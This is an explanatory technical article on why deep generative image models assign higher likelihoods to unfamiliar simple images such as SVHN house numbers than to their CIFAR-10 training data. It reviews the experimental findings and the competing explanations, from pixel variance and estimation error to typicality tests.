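# Local intrinsic dimension and the likelihood paradox in out-of-distribution detection

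## Why high likelihood for unseen images is a puzzle

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that supplied a model's training data (in-distribution) or not (OOD). The task matters because a neural network returns an answer, often with high confidence, even for inputs unlike anything in its training set. For example, rotating a handwritten digit can make a classifier predict a different digit with near certainty. A detector that screens inputs before the classifier would let a system abstain in such cases or pass them to a person.

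Some detectors rely on generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data. Many of these models also assign each input a likelihood, which is the value of the model's probability density at that input. Unfamiliar inputs should get low likelihoods, but unfamiliar images often get higher likelihoods than images like those in the training data. For example, a model trained only on photographs of animals and vehicles gives higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles, yet it never generates pictures of house numbers. This combination is called the likelihood paradox, and researchers have disputed its cause since it was first reported in 2018.

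### The case for a likelihood threshold

Likelihood-based out-of-distribution (OOD) detection fits a density model to the training inputs, then declines to make a prediction for any input whose density is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this method to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, write the rule with a threshold λ, where the detector accepts an input if its log-likelihood is at least λ and rejects it otherwise. The user can choose λ from in-distribution data alone, for instance so that 95% of held-out images pass. The method therefore needs no class labels or examples of OOD data, which is an advantage because nobody can list in advance everything a deployed system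 might meet.

The training procedure seems to guarantee that the rule works. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the true distribution p* and the model p:

KL(p* ‖ p) = −E[log p(x)] − H(p*)

The expectation E is over inputs x from the true distribution p*, which the training images stand in for. H(p*) is the entropy of p* and doesn't depend on the model, so reducing the divergence means raising the average log-likelihood of the training images. A density must integrate to 1 over the input space, so raising it in one place lowers it in another. The objective doesn't reward density on house numbers when the training set has none, so the model should assign them low density.

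This argument has a gap, because normalisation makes the density integrate to one but does not limit its value at any single point.

### Density against probability mass

The integral of a model's density over a region is the region's probability mass, the probability that a sample from the model falls there. The density at a single point is not a probability.

Suppose a model of a single number x has a density of 0.99 between 0 and 1, and a spike near x = 5 with height 100 and width 0.0001. The interval holds 99% of the probability, and the spike holds 100 × 0.0001, or 1%. If all the training data lie between 0 and 1 and a test point lands on the spike, the test point's density is about 101 times that of any training point. Any minimum-likelihood threshold that accepts the training data therefore accepts the test point too, yet only one in a hundred of the model's samples falls near 5. If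 the spike were a million times narrower and just as high, one sample in a hundred million would land there, and the test point would still have a higher likelihood than every training point.

The effect is far stronger for images, because volume shrinks with every added coordinate. A 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, its ambient dimension. In that space, a cube of side 0.9 has a volume of 0.9 to the power 3,072, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the unit cube. Even if the density inside the small cube were 10¹⁰⁰ times the density around it, the cube would hold almost none of the mass. A region in high dimensions can therefore easily have high density but low mass, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also points out. Such a region yields almost no samples.

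### Models that come with a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same length. Training arranges for the vectors to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the change-of-variables formula then gives the likelihood exactly:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log density at z = f(x). The second measures how much f stretches volume around x. If f stretches the neighbourhood of a one-dimensional x tenfold, the probability that the Gaussian spreads over a length of 10 is packed into a length of 1 around x, so the density at x is ten times the density at z. To generate an image, the model draws z from the Gaussian and applies the inverse of f. Many flows stack coupling layers, which leave half of the vector unchanged and use it to shift and rescale the other half, so that the inverse and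 the determinant take little computation. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows fell around 2021 and 2022 because diffusion models and transformers generated images so well. It returned with TarFlow, a transformer-based flow from a team at Apple, which set new records for likelihood in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024).

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. Training mixes each image with Gaussian noise at many strengths, and a network learns the score at each strength. The score is the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, ∇ log p(x), and it points in the direction where the density rises fastest. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², the score is −x/σ², which points towards the mean and grows in magnitude with distance from it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and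 uses the score to remove the noise step by step.

The same score also yields a likelihood. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, set out the standard method, which follows a deterministic path between an image and pure noise:

dx/dt = a(t) x − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x)

Here a(t) and g(t) describe the noise schedule, and p_t is the density of the noisy images at time t. The log-likelihood of the image is the Gaussian log density at the noisy end of the path plus the integral of the divergence of the right-hand side along the path. This integral corresponds to the log-determinant in a flow. Software usually estimates the divergence with random probes, so the log-likelihood is also an estimate. A continuous normalizing flow uses an equation of the same form, but its network can learn the velocity dx/dt directly.

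### The experiments of 2018

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal had published the same year, separately on Fashion-MNIST, which holds small grey pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, which holds colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, trucks and horses. They then tested each model on unseen images of the same size, using handwritten digits from MNIST for the Fashion-MNIST model and house numbers from SVHN, which come from Google Street View, for the CIFAR-10 model. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

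Each model assigned higher likelihood to an unseen dataset than to test images from the same dataset as its training images. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, and the Fashion-MNIST model averaged 2.958 on its own test images and 1.833 on MNIST. Over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, the gap of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the geometric mean density of SVHN images is about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of CIFAR-10 test images. This may imply little about probability mass, because the difference would cancel if the region around SVHN images were 2.1 times narrower along every coordinate.

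The result did not come from a few outliers, since the histogram of SVHN likelihoods as a whole sat to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram. It also held well beyond the first two pairs:

- Glow trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA rated SVHN higher than CelebA. Trained on the photographs of ImageNet, it rated SVHN much higher, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 slightly higher.
- Two other kinds of model showed the reversal on the first two pairs: PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a code and gives only a lower bound on the likelihood.
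- Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing, and the CIFAR-10 model preferred SVHN throughout its training, so stopping early would not have helped.

Blank images received the highest likelihoods. A uniform grey square scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, compared with 15.773 for random noise (lower values mean higher likelihood).

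Nalisnick and colleagues also split Glow's likelihood into its two terms. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as one would hope, but the volume term was higher for SVHN by enough to reverse the total. The volume term alone does not explain the problem, though, because when they built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, it still gave SVHN the higher likelihood.

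The reversal happens in only one direction, when the training images are varied and the unseen ones are simple. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and a Glow trained on MNIST gave Fashion-MNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST, as the threshold rule requires. Any explanation of the paradox has to account for this asymmetry. The CIFAR-10 model is not much worse at encoding SVHN than a Glow trained on SVHN, at 2.389 bits per dimension compared with 2.057.

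### How large the reversal is, and whether it lasts

Later studies mostly report a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts, across all thresholds. As Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) explain in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and a value near 0 means that the score separates the two sets well but ranks them backwards. The paper cites a 2021 measurement of 0.064 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which means that the SVHN house number scores higher in about 93.6% of pairs.

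Several groups have since repeated the comparison with newer models, using likelihood alone as the score. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, tested a diffusion model and a spline flow, whose layers transform each coordinate with a piecewise rational function. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, used a residual flow, which keeps the layers of a residual network invertible by limiting how much they can stretch their input. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, used a continuous flow.

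| Study | Model | AUROC, trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN unseen | AUROC, trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamkari and colleagues, 2024 | Spline flow | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Kamkari and colleagues, 2024 | Diffusion model | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| Kim and Yoon, 2026 | Residual flow | 0.026 | 0.997 |
| Bomatter and colleagues, 2026 | Continuous flow | 0.105 | 0.980 |

Reversing the score does not solve the problem. It would raise the 0.063 in the left-hand figures to 0.937, but in the right-hand figures the SVHN-trained spline flow would then score only 0.013. Someone who deploys a detector does not know whether the next unfamiliar input will be simpler or more complicated than the training data, so they cannot know in advance whether to reverse the score.

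Numerical error does not explain the diffusion result. Kamkari and colleagues recomputed the likelihoods with more solver steps and more random probes, and the order of CIFAR-10 and SVHN stayed the same. Ding and colleagues found the same reversal with their own CIFAR-10 diffusion model, although it vanished when they trained the model on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that even a Diffusion Transformer, a large modern architecture, failed badly at OOD detection when scored by its training loss.

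Results for other pairs of datasets are less consistent. Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, one of the two original cases, gave 0.073 for the spline flow and 0.240 for the diffusion model in 2024, but 0.880 for the residual flow of Kim and Yoon, which is not a reversal. Kim and Yoon had enlarged the grey images and copied them into three colour channels, so the architecture may not be the only reason for the difference. CIFAR-10 against CelebA ranges from 0.360 to 0.635 across the four models in the table. The paradox is therefore a strong tendency whose size varies with the model and the data. It is most stable for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

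The reversal also seems to occur mainly with images. Kim and colleagues ran a flow with a plain likelihood threshold on 47 tabular datasets, most of them with fewer than 100 features, and its mean AUROC of 0.858 was the best among 14 methods. They call the reversal rare in such data. But they count a failure only when most rival detectors do better by a clear margin, so a dataset on which likelihood has an AUROC below 0.5 is not counted if the rivals also do poorly.

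### Images that the models never draw

These models generate samples that look like their training data, and Kamkari and colleagues stress that the samples never include house numbers. A model that put much of its probability on house numbers would generate them, so the samples are evidence against the crudest version of the idea that the ranking is wrong because the model learned the wrong distribution.

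A finite batch of samples can't prove that a model never generates house numbers, but it can put an upper limit on their probability. If none of 10,000 samples shows a house number, the mass on house numbers is probably below 0.03%. That is far less than the 1% in the spike example, which would have produced about a hundred such samples.

Kamkari and colleagues found that the puzzle is even stronger for images the models generate. They measured how often an image generated by a CIFAR-10 model gets a higher likelihood than an SVHN image. The AUROC was 0.014 for the spline flow and 0.000 to three decimals for the diffusion model, so generated images rank even further below the house numbers than real CIFAR-10 photographs do. The problem also appeared in models trained on MNIST, which had not shown it in 2018. These models rank real digits above clothing, but rank their own generated digits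 below it.

Karczewski and colleagues altered a diffusion model's sampling procedure to search for the images to which the model assigns the highest likelihood. Depending on the noise level at which the search began, it returned blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, all with much higher likelihood than ordinary samples. The training sets contained no cartoons, and the regular sampler never returned such images. Blurring an image raised its likelihood. On a set of face photographs, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image.

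As the spike example shows, a model can assign high density to unseen images and still almost never generate them. This leaves open why a network trained on photographs would form such spikes, and why they would sit under simple images. Explanations fall into three families. The first attributes the paradox to the network, which may misjudge the data or respond to local pixel patterns that nearly all images share. The second holds that density is the wrong quantity to threshold even for a perfect model, because a distribution's samples need not come from its densest points and low-entropy data naturally reach high densities. The third is the geometric account of Kamkari and colleagues, in which simple images lie where the model's density extends in only a few dimensions, so the density there can be very high while the probability mass stays negligible.

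## The view that the model is at fault

One explanation is that the network is at fault. On this view, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a high likelihood because of how it computes densities, and the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would not. If so, a different architecture or training procedure could remove the paradox, so researchers can test the explanation by changing the network and checking whether the paradox remains.

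### Pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues asked when a distribution q of unseen images gets a higher average log-likelihood than the training distribution p*. They approximated log p(x) near a point x₀ by a quadratic function, known as a second-order expansion, and averaged it over each distribution. The difference is then

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ∇log p(x₀)ᵀ (E_q[x] − E_p*[x]) + ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

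The first term multiplies the slope of the log density at x₀ by the difference between the two average images. The second term multiplies the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives ∇² log p(x₀), by the difference between the covariance matrices Σ_q and Σ_p*, which describe how widely each set of images spreads around x₀. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product.

If both datasets have the same average image and x₀ is that image, the slope term vanishes and only the curvature term remains. SVHN and CIFAR-10 roughly meet this condition, since their averages differ by less than 38 at every coordinate on a scale from 0 to 255. Near a peak the log density curves downwards, so it is higher for images close to the peak than for images far from it. Data with a lower variance therefore get a higher average likelihood.

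In the version of Glow with a constant volume term, that term has no curvature. The difference reduces to

−(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_q,c − V_p*,c)

Here σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, and c runs over the three colour channels. V is a channel's pixel variance summed over its 1,024 positions, and α_c depends on the network's weights. Because α_c² can't be negative, the sign of each channel's term depends only on the data. V is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, so all three channels contribute to a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are.

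The formula fits several observations. It predicts the asymmetry of the paradox, since swapping the two datasets changes the sign. ImageNet has the highest pixel variance of the colour datasets and SVHN the lowest, and their likelihoods under a Glow trained on ImageNet follow the order the formula predicts. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

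Two simplifications weaken the claim that the weights don't matter. The derivation includes the effect of each input value on the output at the same position but ignores its effect on other outputs through the coupling layers, and it treats pixels as uncorrelated.

A rough calculation suggests that pixel variance accounts for only a small part of the gap. If a model treats every coordinate as an independent Gaussian with the variance of CIFAR-10, v_p*, then data with variance v_q gain ½(1 − v_q/v_p*) in log-likelihood per coordinate over the training data. With the variances above, SVHN gains about 0.13 bits per dimension. The gap under the standard Glow was 1.075 bits, more than eight times as large. Most of the gap probably comes from relations between pixels, which a flow models but independent Gaussians leave out.

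Models without neural networks can also make this kind of error. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, give a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. Data clustered near −1 and +1 would produce such a fit. Song and colleagues argue that image models are probably mis-specified too, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces the data distribution, and that high likelihoods for OOD images should therefore not be surprising.

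### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside trained flows to see where the high likelihoods come from. If x_id is the part of the image that a coupling layer leaves unchanged, the layer turns the rest, x_change, into

y = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

A network computes the shift t and the scale s from x_id. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log-likelihood, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies the remainder after the shift, which lowers the Gaussian term. The layer can therefore use a large s only where −t closely predicts x_change, so the likelihood is high when the layer can predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

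For a single layer, if the prediction errors have a typical size e, the best scale is exp(s) = 1/e, and each coordinate contributes −log e plus a constant to the log-likelihood. Halving the error therefore adds one bit per coordinate. A flow would produce about the 1.075-bit gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 if its errors were 2.1 times smaller on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

Common flows hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel's immediate neighbours stay visible. A pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black, whether the picture shows a shoe or a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP, a coupling flow that preceded Glow, on Fashion-MNIST, and its layers predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well. The scale s was largest in plain backgrounds and patches of a single colour. Simple images have more of these areas, so they get higher likelihoods.

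The layers can also pass information to one another. In one flow trained only on images of clothing, the layers alternately hid the top and bottom halves of the image. Given a digit, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next two reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly. Training on clothing can't teach a network to infer one half of a digit from the other, so Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the first layer encodes the top half in the values of the bottom half and the second layer decodes it.

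They then made both shortcuts harder to use:

- With a mask that forces information to pass through several layers before it returns to the same quarter of the image, Fashion-MNIST scored higher than MNIST on average. A flow trained on CelebA still scored SVHN slightly higher than CelebA.
- With a narrow bottleneck inside the networks that compute s and t, the likelihood of MNIST fell while that of Fashion-MNIST stayed the same. On CelebA the ranking improved, but SVHN again kept a slight lead.

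Kirichenko and colleagues made a larger change by training the flow on features instead of pixels. They passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the 1,792 numbers it produced. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.060 to 0.733, and it exceeded 0.999 for the other five pairings of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. The features still have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimension alone does not cause the failure. However, they carry what the classifier learned from ImageNet, so the improvement is not due to the flow alone.

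### What a flow's likelihood measures

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) tested how much of Glow's likelihood depends on local patterns. They subtracted from each pixel the mean of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, made a histogram of the differences, and scored each image by how common its differences were. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. For a small Glow limited to 8 by 8 patches, the correlation was above 0.95.

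They also combined pairs of images using the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). An image built from the amplitudes of one picture and the phases of another looks like the picture that supplied the phases. But its likelihood under Glow had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the picture that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the picture that supplied the phases. Glow's likelihood therefore depends very little on what the image shows.

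Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large general collection, ranked images by likelihood almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that SVHN got the highest likelihood whichever dataset they trained on. This suggests a reason for the asymmetry of the paradox. A model trained on SVHN correctly ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10, but a model trained on CIFAR-10 also ranks SVHN higher, so the first model's success may have little to do with learning what house numbers look like.

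Glow has a multi-scale design, which let Schirrmeister and colleagues separate coarse from fine structure. After each of the first two scales, part of the vector goes straight to the output and the rest continues through the flow. The total log-likelihood is the sum of one contribution per scale, and the early scales dominate it. The last scale, a 4 by 4 grid, holds more information about the object. When the researchers exchanged the last-scale values of two images and inverted the flow, the object classes switched too. Last-scale contributions from models trained on different datasets had a mean correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.99 for full likelihoods. Using the last scale alone as the score raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929.

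### Subtracting a background model

If local patterns swamp the likelihood, a second model that captures only those patterns could cancel them. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that an image consists of a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). Their score is

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

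Here p_θ is the ordinary model and p_θ₀ is the background model. Ren and colleagues train the background model on copies of the training images in which they replace random pixels, typically 10% to 20%, with random values. This damages the shapes of objects but preserves the overall statistics. If both models fit the background equally well, the background terms cancel and the score becomes log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S).

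Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the plain likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels in an image, and the ratio removed most of this effect. The problem also appeared in a model of bacterial DNA, where the likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. The ratio raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755.

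Schirrmeister and colleagues instead used a model trained on Tiny Images as the background, and others have used an image compressor. The table shows how these changes affected detection.

| Study | Change | Training data / unseen data | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Flow on classifier features | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | Last scale only | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.088 | 0.929 |
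| Schirrmeister and colleagues | Ratio to a Tiny Images model | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 |
| Ren and colleagues | Ratio to a model of perturbed images | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Ren and colleagues | Ratio to a model of perturbed images | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | Fully connected layers instead of convolutions | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.15 | 0.81 |

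The gains are large but have limits. Ren and colleagues tuned their background model on a different set of OOD images, so their method partly loses the advantage of needing no OOD examples. The background model must also resemble the main model. When Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted the log-likelihood of a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images from that of a Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.166. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which contain similar photographs, improved only from 0.517 to 0.668.

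The ratio can also worsen detection in cases that the plain likelihood handles well. In 2026, Kim and Yoon applied a likelihood ratio to their residual flow. It raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.851, but lowered it from 0.979 to 0.087 with MNIST as the training data and Fashion-MNIST as the unseen data.

### Differences between architectures

If the true distribution of Fashion-MNIST images determined how they rank against MNIST digits, all well-fitted models should roughly agree. But the AUROC was 0.073 for the spline flow of Kamkari and colleagues, 0.880 for the residual flow of Kim and Yoon, and 0.108 and 0.133 for the RealNVP and Glow models of Kirichenko and colleagues. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) also reports that results for this pair of datasets vary drastically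 between models. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the reversal to convolutional networks and coupling layers, because it was less severe in MAF and BNAF, two flows built from dense networks.

The cleanest comparison is in the last row of the table, where Schirrmeister and colleagues changed Glow's layers and kept the data fixed. The spline and residual flows are weaker evidence because their images were not prepared in the same way. In the Glow comparison, the fully connected model was the better detector even though it fitted Fashion-MNIST worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9 for the convolutional model.

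The reversal for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is much more stable. It also appears in PixelCNN++, the residual flow and the diffusion model, which have no coupling layers, so the mechanism that Kirichenko and colleagues found can't be the whole cause. They suspected that their conclusions would extend to other kinds of flow, but did not test this. All these models may share a bias toward smooth images, or the photographs themselves may have a property that any good model would reproduce.

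### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the failures come from estimation error, the difference between the model and the true distribution. They consider it reasonable that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, meaning that no input has positive density under both distributions, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero on every house number and positive on every CIFAR-10 photograph, and a likelihood threshold on a perfect model would separate them with an AUROC of 1.

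Zhang and colleagues also consider the case where the supports overlap. No detector can then be perfect, because some inputs could have come from either distribution. The best possible score is the ratio p(x)/q(x) of the in-distribution density to the OOD density, so a wrong model whose density is proportional to this ratio detects the OOD data better than p itself. To demonstrate this, they treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. With CelebA as the OOD data, the true model had an AUROC of 0.96 and the less accurate smaller model had 0.98.

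Later papers summarise this work in conflicting ways. Kim and Yoon cite it for the claim that the paradox can arise even when a model estimates the training distribution perfectly. Bomatter and colleagues say the case against the typical-set explanation attributes the failures to estimation error. Their reading matches the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues. A perfect model can fail only if the supports overlap, and Zhang and colleagues consider such overlap implausible for these datasets.

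Their argument depends on the assumption that the supports are disjoint, which they acknowledge is untestable. Overlap would also be less strange than they suggest, since statisticians often classify data from overlapping distributions. Even if the supports are disjoint, the argument does not explain why the model's error leads it to rank house numbers high. A flow with a Gaussian base has positive density everywhere, so it would be wrong on every OOD image, including those it correctly ranks low. The work on local patterns is still needed to explain which OOD images receive high likelihoods.

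Training experiments provide more direct evidence for this view. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of Fashion-MNIST while lowering that of MNIST. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of Fashion-MNIST fell only from −1550 to −1562, or about 0.02 bits per pixel. The same architecture can therefore fit the data almost equally well with or without the paradox. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained a similar separation with RealNVP, but the improvement did not carry over to other datasets. A flow they trained to lower the likelihood of CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

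Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that the likelihood of the training images doesn't rule out high densities elsewhere. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of OOD images, there is another density that matches the original on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the OOD images. The proof keeps the density unchanged in balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half the probability mass, and moves the rest into a very small region around the OOD images. The density a network learns therefore depends on its architecture and training procedure.

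### Why the images never appear in samples

The density in that proof puts at least half of its mass around the OOD images, so at least half of its samples would resemble them, whereas a real flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers. A bias towards predictable pixels explains the high likelihood of smooth images but not how much probability the model gives them, so it does not explain their absence from the samples.

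Zhang and colleagues sketch a reason for the absence. It works like the spike example, but also shows that the model's fit to real data need hardly suffer. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar image is then slightly more probable than each real one, yet the average log-likelihood of real data falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. If there are only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking, and only one sample in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A model can therefore generate good samples, score well on held-out data and still fail as a detector.

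This works only if the OOD images occupy far less volume than the training images. Zhang and colleagues find that plausible, because many more combinations of pixels make a textured pattern than a smooth one. For instance, there are only 256 solid grey images at 8 bits per pixel, whereas random noise can take any combination of pixel values. But they did not measure the volumes for real datasets, and they say it is difficult to determine whether the difference exists.

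## The view that density is the wrong quantity to threshold

Some researchers doubt that even a perfect model would assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers after training on CIFAR-10. They attribute the failure to thresholding density rather than to the network, because a distribution's true density need not be higher at inputs that belong to the distribution than at inputs that don't.

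### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its log density at distance r from the centre is

log p(x) = −(3072/2) log(2π) − r²/2

so the density peaks at the centre, where r is 0. For a sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that each average 1. Its mean is therefore 3,072 and its standard deviation about 78, which puts nearly every sample close to a distance of √3072, or 55.4. Fewer than one sample in ten trillion lies within 50 of the centre.

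Samples almost never fall near the centre because the region there has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r to the power 3,071, and it grows faster than the density falls until r reaches about 55.4. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample, so any minimum-likelihood threshold that accepts the samples also accepts the centre. Estimation error is not the cause, because the Gaussian is the true distribution here.

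Image models behave similarly. Of all the inputs Nalisnick and colleagues gave their Fashion-MNIST model, an all-black image had the highest density, but the model never generated one.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick and three of his 2018 co-authors built a detector on this idea in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They proposed to accept inputs only if they lie in the typical set, the region that holds nearly all of a distribution's mass. The formal definition covers sequences of N independent inputs. A sequence is typical if

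| −(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) − H(p) | ≤ ε

Here H(p) is the entropy of p and ε is a small tolerance. As N grows, the average on the left converges to H(p), so nearly every sequence of samples from p is typical. For a single input and the Gaussian above, the condition becomes ½ |3072 − r²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius 55.4. The centre fails this condition for any ε below 1,536.

For image models, they estimated the entropy as the average of −log p over the training images. They then drew many batches of M images from held-out data and set ε so that 99% of the batch averages fell within ε of the entropy. The test rejects a batch of new images if its average is more than ε above or below the entropy. The table gives the percentage of unseen batches that it rejected.

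| Model and training data | Unseen data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ten images from the same source, the test fixed both original failures, and it rejected at most 2% of in-distribution batches in the Glow experiments. It failed completely in the last row, because the PixelCNN gave letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, so no test on the likelihood could tell them apart. The same thing happened when a Glow trained on CelebA was tested on CIFAR-10. The test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches under the CIFAR-10 Glow, even at M = 150.

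### Judging one image at a time

The case for typicality is weaker when a detector must judge each image separately, as one that screens a classifier's inputs usually must. The Gaussian's log density is a sum over 3,072 independent coordinates, so even a single sample averages over many terms, but the pixels of an image depend on one another. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that the known proofs that log density concentrates in this way cover only special families of distributions, which do not include natural images.

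They tested the idea anyway by scoring each image on how far its log-likelihood lies from the in-distribution median. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.16 for plain likelihood to 0.69, but against CelebA it fell from 0.88 to 0.77. In 2026 Kim and Yoon ran a similar single-image test on their residual flow, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.026 to 0.887 against SVHN but fell from 0.635 to 0.363 against CelebA. On a Glow model, the same test reached only 0.493 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, about chance. A two-sided test doesn't distinguish likelihoods above the median from those below it, so it helps only when the likelihoods of out-of-distribution images lie well outside the in-distribution range.

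A flow maps images to a Gaussian space, so one can also measure typicality there, by checking whether an image's vector z has a length near √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, explain why this can fail. In five dimensions, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has exactly the typical length, although its first coordinate is unusually large. In 3,072 dimensions, the first coordinate of such a vector would be 55 standard deviations from its mean. The Gaussian density depends only on length, so this vector has the same density as an ordinary sample of that length, and no rule based on density alone can tell the two apart.

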